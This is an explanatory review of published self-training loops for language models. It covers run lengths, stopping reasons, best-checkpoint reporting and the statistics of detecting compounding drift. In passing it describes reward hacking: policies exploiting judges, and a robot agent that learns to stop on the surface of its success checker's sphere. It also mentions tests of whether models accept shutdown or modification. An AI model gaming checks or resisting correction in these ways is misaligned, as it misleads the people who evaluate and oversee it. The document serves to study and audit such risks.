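# Few Iterations and Short Runs in Published Self-Training Experiments

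## What is a self-training loop, and what counts as a round?

In a self-training loop, a language model produces outputs, a scoring process selects some of them, and developers train the model on the selection, then repeat these steps. The loop replaces some of the human work otherwise needed to finish a language model, such as writing example answers or judging which of two answers is better. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the growing interest in such loops. Human work is expensive, and models that approach human level on a task may have little left to learn from it. The paper also requires that a self-improvement process run without human labelling or correction once it has started, and that it be iterative, with the results of one pass feeding the next. Other models may take part.

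A round is one full pass through generating, judging and training. Many researchers call it an iteration, a cycle or a generation. A step is a single update of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a round may contain one step or thousands. The model being trained is called the policy, and a model that scores its outputs is called the judge.

### One round of self-rewarding training

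In self-rewarding training, the policy is also the judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024). The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats it as the first widely noted training loop that was truly recursive, because the policy and its source of reward changed together.

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and two sets of seed data. The first held 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The second held 1,630 examples of judging answers. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written verdicts, so the researchers had a model write verdicts and kept those that agreed with the human ranking. Ordinary fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1.

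The loop then began with a separate, fixed model writing new prompts in the style of the seed data. M1 wrote four candidate answers to each prompt and scored every answer from 0 to 5, adding a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. M1's scores for the same answer could vary, so the researchers averaged three scores for each answer. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and dropped the prompt if the two scores were equal. This left 3,964 preference pairs.

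The last operation was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a chosen answer over a rejected one without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where π is the policy, π₀ is a reference copy (usually the policy as it stood before the training began), σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the reference copy holds the policy back. The result was M2. M2 then answered and scored prompts in its turn, 6,942 pairs came out, and DPO on those gave M3, where the experiment stopped.

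Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first, M1, came from ordinary fine-tuning on seed data, so the model trained on its own scored answers only twice. Human input also remained in the seed data, the scoring instructions and the choice of prompt writer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same observation about many later methods of this family.

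### How the loops differ

In a self-rewarding loop, the judge and the policy share weights, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. Other loops keep the judge frozen. A frozen judge applies the same standard in every round, but once the policy's answers satisfy every criterion the judge can assess, the scores no longer separate good answers from bad. A changing judge may avoid this limit, but a score of 4 in round five may not mean the same thing as a 4 in round one. The policy can also learn to exploit weaknesses in either kind of judge.

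*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that trains during the loop with a frozen one. In this loop, a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and the judge scores the answers. The judge trains on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, for example with the solver's answer above the challenger's. With a frozen judge, the solver did about as well for three rounds, then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. Someone who had stopped at round three would have concluded that the choice of judge hardly mattered. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) keeps the judge's weights frozen while the loop revises the reward that the judge applies.

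Many loops do not need a judge. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that sets itself programming tasks, which a computer can check by running code. Where no answer key exists, a majority vote may stand in for one. *TTRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to questions without labels. The model answers each question many times, and an answer scores 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Unlike an answer key, the majority answer can change as the model trains.

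Loops also differ in where each round starts. Self-rewarding training uses continued training, so M2 starts from M1 and M3 from M2. Zelikman and colleagues instead reset the model to its original weights every round and carried over only the newly generated data. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Beyond Human Data*, they say to limit drift from the base model. They report that resetting performed about as well as continued training on the target task and much better on other tasks.

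The evidence on which variant learns more is mixed. In *SELF* (2023), resetting the model and training it on the data from all rounds gained 3.18 points on school mathematics, while continued training on each round's data in turn gained 0.38. Training on all rounds' data together without the reset gained 2.73, so most of the advantage came from keeping the old data. In *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) worked with models that read images as well as text and got their best results from continued training, which scored 57.2% on a test of visual mathematics, compared with 55.1% with resets. The choice also affects how far the weights move over a long run. After ten rounds, continued training leaves them ten training runs away from the original, while resets leave them only one run away, so any drift with resets must have been passed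 on through the data.

Finally, a loop may change only text and leave the weights alone. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) let a model read records of a system's attempts at a task and propose a better prompt, which they keep if it scores higher on a small batch. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses a simpler round, in which the model receives its current instruction and four inputs it got wrong, then writes a new instruction of under 120 words. Agents that store notes on past attempts improve in a similar way. By contrast, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its weights directly and tests each edit, without any training.

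### Why run lengths are hard to compare

Three rounds of DPO, 200 steps of reinforcement learning and 100 prompt rewrites are different amounts of change, and they can't be converted into a common unit. Even among loops that train weights, what happens in a round varies widely. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a challenger and a solver much like those of Chu and colleagues, but with far larger batches. The answer counts below come from multiplying the published settings, and the step counts for Yuan and colleagues are calculated assuming one pass over the pairs in batches of 16.

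| Loop | Steps in one round | Answers sampled in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | about 248, then about 434 | at least 15,856, then at least 27,768 |
| Zelikman and colleagues, arithmetic | 40 at first, 20% more each round | 10,000, plus second tries with the answer as a hint |
| Chu and colleagues | 5 challenger, 15 solver, 8 judge | 9,600 in solver training |
| *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* | 5 challenger, 10 solver | 40,960 in solver training |
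| Liu and colleagues | varies; 10,000 in the whole run | 180,000 to 2.88 million |

The last row has a wide range because Liu and colleagues varied the length of a round. They held training at 10,000 steps and changed how much of their 180,000 queries the model worked through before it trained on the results, from all of them down to 6.25%. The smallest share gave about sixteen times as many rounds as the largest. Accuracy on their own test stayed between 41.0% and 43.1%, and was lowest with the shortest rounds, where frequent switching between answering and training made learning unstable. As rounds shrink, the loop turns into ordinary online reinforcement learning, in which the model continually trains on fresh answers and a round has no natural boundary, so the number of rounds depends partly on how researchers choose to count them.

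The size of a step depends on the batch and on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, so steps are a less concrete unit than they seem. The solver in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* trains for ten steps in a row because a single step hardly changes its ability. Researchers also count steps differently. Chu and colleagues list a solver batch of 128 tasks split into mini-batches of 32, which in common reinforcement learning software means four weight updates inside one reported step. The number of steps can also vary between rounds of the same experiment. On Zelikman and colleagues' schedule, a sixteenth round has about 616 steps, fifteen times as many as the first.

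The number of samples generated can be counted for prompt rewriting as well as weight training, but it measures effort. Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt loop with reinforcement learning that used 24,000 rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task and its score. The prompt loop did 6% better on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

The most direct measure of how much training has changed a policy is its distance from the starting model. This is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the trained policy than under the original. It is zero when the two are identical. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against an imperfect reward model and graded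 them with a better one. Under reinforcement learning, quality as graded by the better model followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve rises, peaks and falls. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same form fits DPO and related methods, so DPO and reinforcement learning runs can at least be plotted on the same axis.

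Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL than picking the best of n answers, for which KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.64 for the best of four. KL also does not grow linearly with training. In their runs without a KL penalty, it rose roughly with the square of the step count, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadrupled it. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) points out that KL cannot be computed exactly in most cases, so it has to be estimated from samples. The most serious problem for studying drift, which Gao and colleagues also note, is that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while KL stays low. For example, if a model became less honest on a few rare questions, its average KL over ordinary prompts might barely change.

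### Drift, compounding and audits

Drift is a change across rounds in a property that the loop's designers did not mean to change, such as honesty, safety or the judge's standard. It compounds when each round's change makes the next round's change larger. Suppose a cook salts the soup by taste every evening and then eats it. If the cook adds one more gram of salt each week, the soup drifts. If saltier soup also dulls the cook's palate, the drift compounds, and the weekly increase grows from one gram in the first week to one and a half in the second and more than two in the third. The cook doesn't notice because the palate used to check the soup has changed too, but a guest would notice immediately.

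Majority voting can produce the same effect in a language model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the most common answer is wrong, training rewards it and gives correct answers no reward. The model then produces the wrong answer more often, which increases that answer's share of the next vote.

A loop may end in collapse, a large loss of quality after earlier gains, often while the loop's own score stays high. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related but extreme case in a small model on competition mathematics. The share of answers that agreed with the majority climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy was already low, since the majority had been wrong on most problems from the start, but agreement alone would have looked like steady progress. A plateau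 is milder, with little or no gain from further rounds. Zelikman and colleagues reached one because problems the model cannot solve yield no reasoning to train on.

Telling these outcomes apart requires an audit, which is a measurement made by a grader outside the loop and not used to choose training data, checkpoints or settings. Many reported scores do not meet this standard. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) replaces the old model with a newly trained one only if the validation score improves, so the surviving model's validation score can never fall, even if the model gets worse in other ways. Chu and colleagues stopped each run when its average benchmark score began to drop and reported the checkpoint before the decline. They therefore used the same benchmarks to help choose the models and to measure them.

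Even a clean measurement needs enough rounds to show a trend. In the experiment of Yuan and colleagues, the average length of answers rose from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 over the three models, and the second rise was more than twice the first. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.48% to 33.07% to 31.86%, and the second fall was about half the first. The growth in length seems to be compounding, while the loss of accuracy seems to be tapering off. But each series has only two changes, so chance could have produced either pattern. Short runs therefore leave open whether compounding drift could go unnoticed in the first few rounds, and how far results from those rounds apply to systems that go on improving themselves for much longer.

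## How long are the published runs, and why do they stop?

Loops that train a model on its own open-ended answers have usually run for two to four rounds. Four experiments from 2024 set this pattern. Their models are now several generations old, so they don't represent current practice, but newer loops still borrow their designs. Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds, two of them using the model's own scores. SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), ran for four rounds and trains a model to prefer human-written answers over its own from the previous round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also with four rounds, extends self-rewarding by having the model evaluate its own judgments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained their method, DICE, for two rounds in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* and reported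 a third in an appendix.

Runs have grown little since. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) completed two rounds and got no usable training data from a third. HSIR, another self-improvement method, stopped after three rounds, while RemoteZero, a loop that needs no human labels, reached six. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) is a census of papers on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems whose improvements help them improve further. It lists three loops that ran into trouble in later rounds: ECG-RSI, which works on electrocardiograms; DataFoundry, which prepares training data; and DA-RSIR, which works on recommendations.

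| Loop | Status | Rounds | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | History | 3 | Scores still rising, limits of iteration left as an open question |
| SPIN | History | 4 | Gains almost exhausted |
| Meta-Rewarding | History | 4 | Scores still rising |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues (DICE) | History | 2, then a third | Third round lost most of the gain |
| Huang and colleagues (G-Zero) | Current | 2, then a third attempt | Filter rejected all 1,994 training pairs |
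| HSIR | Current | 3 | Lack of computing power |
| Chu and colleagues | Current | Varies | Stopped when the average benchmark score began to drop |
| ECG-RSI | Current | 3 | Outside gains almost exhausted |
| DataFoundry | Current | At least 3 | Best after round 2 |
| DA-RSIR | Current | At least 5 | Best after round 4 |

Researchers stop because another round costs too much, the gains have run out, the training signal has faded, or the next round fails. The reason determines what we can infer from a short run about the rounds that were never run. When a team runs out of money, its stopping point is unrelated to its scores, so its curve is a fair sample of early rounds, though the later ones remain unknown. The length of the published run does depend on the scores if the team stopped because they fell.

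### Cost

Training often takes fewer resources than sampling answers, scoring them and evaluating the model. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and had their 70-billion-parameter model score each one three times, so building the training pairs took at least 47,568 scores in the first self-rewarded round and 83,304 in the second. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained much smaller models for only 300 steps a round, on eight GPUs, but they sampled 16 answers per prompt. Grading one of their two benchmarks was so expensive that they replaced its usual judge with an open model.

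Yuan and colleagues write that they "only ran three iterations in a single setting" and list the limits of iterative training among the questions still to explore. They do not cite cost as a reason for stopping. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. The model's win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%, so the last round added almost as much as the one before. The Meta-Rewarding model climbed from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the same benchmark that corrects for answer length, and it was also still improving when its run ended. The two experiments therefore don't show where the gains would level off.

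Later researchers have sometimes treated these stopping points as evidence of the method's limits. To explain the drop in their own third round, Chen, Liu and colleagues call it a known challenge and cite Yuan and colleagues as having improved only up to three iterations. But Yuan and colleagues chose to run only three.

### Gains that run out

SPIN's scores were levelling off when the run ended. The model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks began at 58.14, and the four rounds added 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. This plateau was almost inevitable because SPIN always treats the human answer as the better one. Once the model writes like the humans in its data, there is no difference left to learn from. A fifth round would probably have changed little, so stopping there leaves less unknown than stopping a run that was still improving.

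The plateau may not show up in the loop's own score, so a team that watches only that score may see no reason to stop. In ECG-RSI, Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. But the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then to 0.38, and three of the seven got worse in the last round.

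G-Zero is harder to read. In each round, one model, the proposer, writes questions with hints, and another, the generator, answers each question both with and without its hint. DPO then trains the generator to prefer the hinted answer even when it can't see the hint. The proposer's reward is

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | q, a₍<t₎) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₍<t₎) ],

where q is the question, h the hint and a₁ to a_T the words, or pieces of words, in the unassisted answer. The reward is high when the hint makes the generator's original answer look much less likely, which is supposed to happen when the question is hard and the hint is informative. No judge takes part.

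Huang and colleagues tested the loop on two models and concluded that the gains compound. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average of seven scores rose by 0.31 points in the first round and 0.82 in the second. For Qwen3-8B-Base, however, the gain fell from 1.01 points to 0.47.

The choice of average also matters, because four of the seven scores come from the same instruction-following test, marked in different ways. If conversation, instruction following and mathematics each count for a third, Qwen gains 1.12 points in the first round and 0.12 in the second, while Llama gains 0.20 and then 1.48. Qwen's improvement seems to be levelling off and Llama's speeding up, although both models were trained with the same method for the same number of rounds.

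Results also differ by skill. Qwen's mathematics score rose by 1.24 points after training on 100 pairs and by 2.97 after 730, then stayed there in the second round. Its conversation score rose slightly in the first round, then fell below its starting level. An average score can therefore keep rising after some of the scores in it have stopped rising or begun to fall.

### A training signal that fades

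A loop can also stop learning while its answers still have room to improve. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) attributes this to how self-rewarding loops choose their training pairs. The chosen and rejected answers both come from the current model, so as the model improves, the rejected answers improve too and become harder to tell apart from the chosen ones.

The DPO formula shows why this weakens training. At the start of a round, the policy and its reference copy are identical, so the gradient of the loss for one pair, which sets the direction and size of the weight update, is

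−(β/2) [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ].

The first term in the brackets pushes the model towards the chosen answer, and the second pushes it away from the rejected one. As the answers become more alike, the terms increasingly cancel. If the answers are identical, the gradient is zero, however confident the judge was in its ranking. The model may still make mistakes, but both answers share them, so the comparison cannot correct them. The paper's remedy is to keep the two answers different by taking rejected answers from the original model and using a more advanced version of the model to help select the chosen ones.

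Coarse scores can weaken the signal earlier, when the loop forms its pairs. A judge that gives whole marks from 0 to 5 cannot separate two answers that both deserve a 4. While preparing their seed data, Yuan and colleagues found so many 4s that they discarded some to balance the set. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect coarse scores are why a self-judging loop modelled on Yuan's barely improved their stronger starting model, whose answers were already good.

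DICE avoids whole marks. After DPO, the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old model's can itself serve as a reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

An answer scores well if the last round of training made it more likely. Chen, Liu and colleagues subtract a length penalty from the score and replay some of the original preference data to keep the loop anchored. The scores are continuous, so ties are rare. But the scores depend on what the previous round trained on. In round one, that was the original preference data. By round three, it included the loop's own rankings, so any error in those rankings could pass into the next set.

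### Failure in the next round

DICE (Chen, Liu and colleagues) seemed to work for two rounds of its self-judging loop, but a third round reversed most of the gains. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model and loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
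| Zephyr 7B, self-judging | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, self-judging | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

With DICE, Zephyr lost about five sixths of its gain in one round, and Llama lost about three quarters. Llama trained on its own verdicts ended up worse than it began. These drops are too large to be explained by an unlucky set of test prompts. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and both DICE models fell by nearly seven points. The experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary if the whole run were repeated, but the drop did occur in two different models.

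Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that using the same prompts in every round may be the cause. Another possibility is that they tuned the method for a short run. They chose the proportion of replayed data based on benchmark results over two rounds, then kept that proportion for the third. The setting that works best over two rounds may not be the safest over three, and an experiment that ended on schedule would not have shown the difference.

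The third round of G-Zero failed before the generator could train because the filter rejected all 1,994 pairs. Huang and colleagues keep the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, to avoid pushing the generator too far from its usual answers. They also apply fixed rules that discard pairs whose hinted answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the unassisted one, highly repetitive, or full of copied or leaked prompt text. Keeping the lower half always leaves some pairs, so the fixed rules presumably caused the failure.

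There had been little warning of this in the second round, when the average score rose for both models. The median δ also rose, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that the proposer was keeping pace with a stronger generator.

Results from other recent loops began to get worse at a similar point. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that DataFoundry's score on finance tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 in the round after its best, and that DA-RSIR peaked in round four and declined in round five. In another system, which rewrites the software around a model rather than its weights, the fifth version scored below the starting version on two outside benchmarks. All of these declines came between the third and fifth rounds, when many other experiments end. However, Chen, Zhu and Zheng list these cases because their results got worse, so they are not a random sample.

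Some loops that do not update the model's weights have run much longer. The same census describes a robot that went through 123 rounds of learning new skills. The loop accepted a change only after it had passed several tests, but the robot never completed its target task. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object drew a sphere around the object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The run also depended on people, who made about two repairs for every change the loop accepted.

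### Stopping at the peak

Suppose two loops both score 50, 55 and 57 in their first three rounds, but with more rounds the first would level off at 58 and the second would fall to 40. If both teams stop after round three, they publish the same table. If both continue but report only their best round, they publish nearly the same score, 58 and 57. Either way, readers don't see the later scores, which they need to tell a plateau from a collapse.

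Some published results come from before a run declined, including the checkpoints that Chu and colleagues reported. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared different amounts of replayed data by the best score each setting reached. For Zephyr trained only on replayed data, that score was 13.40, from the first round. The score fell to 4.58 in the second round, which the paper reports in a different table. A reader who saw only the comparison would think the run had improved slightly, when it had in fact collapsed.

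Researchers can also select among checkpoints within a round. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and decided when to stop by having another model, Claude 2, compare each checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one. This is ordinary practice and probably mattered little here, because the rounds were short and left few checkpoints to choose from. In a longer round, it could hide a decline after the best checkpoint.

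Even a mathematical guarantee may cover only the best round. Huang and colleagues prove a result for an idealized version of G-Zero. In a run of T rounds, there is some round t₀ for which

J(π*) − J(πₜ₀) ≤ C √( d log(1 + T/(λd)) / T ).

Here J is the average quality of the answers minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π* is the best policy the method could reach, d is the number of features the proof uses to describe an answer, and λ is a small constant that stabilizes training. C depends on how well the proposer's questions cover the target task and how often the training pairs are mislabelled. The theorem does not identify t₀ and gives no guarantee for the rounds after it, so a later collapse would be consistent with the proof. The bound is also useful only when T is large compared with d, and the experiment completed two rounds.

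Picking the best round also makes improvement look larger than it is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how much apparent progress a loop can make when nothing improves. The loop scores its starting system and N proposals on a noisy test, and adopts a proposal whenever it beats the current best. If all the systems are equally good, the i-th proposal wins only when it has the highest of i + 1 random scores, which has a probability of 1/(i + 1). The expected number of adopted proposals is therefore

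1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

or 2.9 for 25 proposals and 4.2 for 99. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 99 proposals produce an expected gain of 2.51σ, while an independent audit would on average find no gain at all. The calculation assumes that every score has its own independent error. Real systems often take the same test questions, so their errors tend to move together, and the true effect may be smaller.

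Declines call for caution for the same reason. If five rounds are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of the five scores will be about 1.16σ above the true level, so an equally good sixth round will, on average, look like a fall of that size. In Athanor, a system that automates research on training methods, researchers retested 23 of the best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The candidates had not changed between tests, so their first scores were partly luck.

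*RSIBench-Data* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve a model's training data. Of 23 searches that continued past their best score, 18 ended on a lower one. This is weaker evidence of decline than it seems, because a search cannot end above its highest score, so the other five can only have ended level with it. The count also doesn't show how far the scores fell or how much of each peak was luck. Still, the best attempt is a poor guide to where a search will end, so researchers need to report the final round, or one they chose before the run began.

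### How often do researchers check more than one round?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured how common such checks are. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant, and found 173. Of these, 114 reported running an improvement loop and evaluating the result. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. The field is very young, with 106 of the 173 papers posted since the start of September 2026.

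Forty-five of the 90 papers claim that gains accumulate over rounds. Of these, 27 (60%) report an audit across rounds or checkpoints, though in six of the 27 the test was only partly separate from the choices made in the loop. Four others audit only the end results of repeated runs, and 14 do neither. Only seven report both the loop's own score and an audit score for the same rounds, the comparison most likely to show that a loop is improving only on its own score.

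Repeated runs are rarer. Only 20 of the 90 papers (22%) evaluate two or more runs of the whole loop, and 66 (73%) describe a single run or give no number. Without repeats, readers can't tell whether a rise over three rounds came from the method or from one lucky run. In 11 papers, the reported checkpoint is the one that scored best on the benchmark presented. Among the older experiments, SPIN, Meta-Rewarding and the original self-rewarding paper all evaluate results across rounds, but none evaluates repeated runs.

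These counts come partly from a language model, which read every paper and proposed the first set of codes. A human then coded 30 randomly chosen papers without seeing the model's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. The model had been wrong on about 19% of 900 codes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng clarified their rules and had the affected items coded again, but no human reviewed the individual codes outside that sample and a separate check of claims about better improvers.

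The model undercounted audits across rounds, finding them in 24% of the sampled papers when the final human-checked figure was 45%. It also too often credited researchers with keeping their test tasks separate from the choices made during the loop. Audited repeats appear in 14% of the human-checked papers that use the label for their own system, compared with 22% in the full count. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that repeated runs are more common than the full count suggests.

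Chen, Zhu and Zheng recorded the number of rounds in each study, but they do not give the distribution in their results or appendices, so their census does not show how long a typical run is. They plan to release the full codes, which would show how many of the 45 papers claiming accumulated gains ran long enough for a third-round reversal like the one in DICE to appear.

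## Could drift that compounds stay hidden for the first few rounds?

Yes. Compounding drift is smallest at the start, and a test of ordinary size can't separate such small changes from noise. Suppose an audit measures how often a model answers honestly, and let Dₜ be the number of percentage points lost after t rounds. Each round carries over some of the old drift and adds some new drift:

Dₜ = a·Dₜ₋₁ + b, with D₀ = 0.

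If a is 1, the total drift grows by the same amount each round. If a is above 1, the drift compounds, because existing drift makes the next change larger. If a is below 1, the loop undoes part of its old drift every round, and the total levels off at b/(1 − a). In a random walk, a is also 1, but b is a random step that is equally likely to go up or down.

| Pattern | a | b, in points | Total after t rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 30 rounds |
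|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5t | 1.5 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Compounding | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2(1.1ᵗ − 1) | 0.7 | 3.2 | 33 |
| Self-limiting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5(1 − 0.8ᵗ) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Random walk | 1 | +0.5 or −0.5 | typically 0.5√t | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The table's settings are hypothetical, and the random walk's total is given as a root mean square because its average is zero. Compounding drift is the smallest of the four after three rounds, but it overtakes self-limiting drift in round eight and constant drift in round eighteen. After thirty rounds, it is more than twice as large as any of the others. Nearly all of its early total comes from b. In the third round, earlier drift adds only 0.1 × 0.42, or 0.042 points.

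Drift that grows faster shows up sooner, but a short run can still miss it. If drift grows by 50% a round, the same initial amount adds up to about 1 point after three rounds and 23 after ten.

In real systems, *a* could exceed 1. Majority voting can reinforce its own mistakes, and *Agent Drift* (2026) describes a similar process in teams of language-model agents whose weights never change. The agents share a memory, so changes in their behaviour affect what they later read and speed up further change. These mechanisms make compounding plausible, but only measurements over many rounds could quantify it.

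### What four checkpoints can detect

When a model's true rate of honest answers is p, the rate measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 50% and 800 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than any of the three-round totals in the table.

Researchers can do a little better by fitting a straight line through all the checkpoints, including the starting model. The standard error of the line's slope is

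σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²,

where σ is the standard error at one checkpoint and t̄ is the average round number. The sum under the root is 5 for four checkpoints and 2,480 for thirty-one, so the slope has a standard error of 0.79 points a round after three rounds and 0.0355 after thirty. The longer run has about eight times as many checkpoints, but its slope is 22 times as precise because the checkpoints also lie further apart.

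*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest drift a test can reliably detect as 2.8 standard errors. A drift of that size has an 80% chance of triggering a test that raises false alarms 5% of the time. By this standard, a three-round run can detect a drift of 2.2 points a round, and a thirty-round run can detect one of 0.1 points. With the drifts in the table, the three-round test raises an alarm in 6% to 10% of cases, depending on the pattern, compared with 5% if there were no drift. A clean result after three rounds therefore gives almost no evidence about which pattern is present.

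These figures hold if each checkpoint gets a fresh random sample of prompts, the model answers each prompt once, the grader applies the same standard throughout, and errors at different checkpoints are independent. Sampling noise is greatest when the rate is near 50%. At 95%, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, but drift must still be nearly 1 point a round for a three-round test to detect it.

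Compounding is much harder to detect than drift, because the evidence for it is a bend in the curve. Over three rounds of the compounding pattern, the third change differs from the first by only 0.042 points. Detecting that bend with 80% probability would take about 44 million fresh prompts at each checkpoint. Over thirty rounds, the bend is large enough to detect with three checkpoints of 800 prompts each. Halfway through, the total is 6 points, whereas a straight line to the endpoint would put it at 16.

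Real tests of behaviour are often less sensitive than this calculation suggests. Kaplan built three, which measure whether a model declines to expand its own resources or role, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. Two use 30 questions, each worded six ways, and the third uses 35 single questions. In comparisons where little or no drift appeared, the smallest detectable drift ranged from 2.5 to 23.3 points. Detecting drift half as large would take four times as many questions.

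Kaplan also had every model answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, but their scores on the self-interest test typically differed by about 3 points, twice the largest three-round total in the table. Most of this noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so a better grader would barely have reduced it.

### Reusing prompts and repeating runs

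Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint removes some of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question.

Testing two models on the same questions removes much of the error that arises when one model happens to get easier questions. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the variance of the difference between two models on shared questions is roughly p(1 − p) per question, about half of what it would be with separate questions. For two checkpoints and 800 prompts each, using the same prompts lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.5 points to 1.8.

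In the statistical model behind Wang's rule, half of a single score's variance comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between answers to the same prompt. If drift lowers the score equally on every prompt, reusing prompts also cuts the standard error of the fitted slope over three rounds from 0.79 to 0.56 points a round. Sampling ten answers to each prompt cuts it to 0.18, which is just enough to detect the constant pattern. Detecting the compounding pattern would take about fifty answers to each prompt.

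But reused prompts can make a curve look more reliable than it is. Wang points out that a training curve drawn from one set of questions shows the noise in the answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. If honesty is slipping on only a few of the 800 prompts, the evaluation will miss the same problem at every checkpoint, and the curve will look smooth.

Using more prompts also can't average out random variation between training runs. A training seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, can shift a model's answers to many questions at once. To measure this variation, researchers have to repeat the whole loop with different seeds. If measurement were the only source of noise, detecting the constant pattern in three rounds would take about twenty runs with fresh prompts or ten with reused ones. Real differences between runs would raise those numbers.

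Repeated runs are especially useful for recognizing a random walk. Over thirty rounds, the random walk in the table would produce an apparently significant slope about half the time, because the slope's standard error accounts for measurement noise but not for random changes in the model that accumulate across rounds. Across repeated runs, those random changes would average out, while drift caused by the method would remain.

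For a fixed training budget, a few long runs give more information about slow drift than many short ones. Twenty runs of three rounds take as much training as two runs of thirty, but they can't detect drift that appears only after the third round, however precisely the first three are measured.

### Drift with no early slope

All four patterns at least change something in the first round. A fifth possibility is a threshold:

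Dₜ = 0 before round k, and Dₜ = J from round k onwards.

With k = 12 and J = 10, a model would behave exactly as before for eleven rounds, then become 10 points less honest in the twelfth. A three-round experiment could not detect this, however many prompts or seeds it used. The sudden reversal in the third round of DICE may have been an example of this kind of delayed change.

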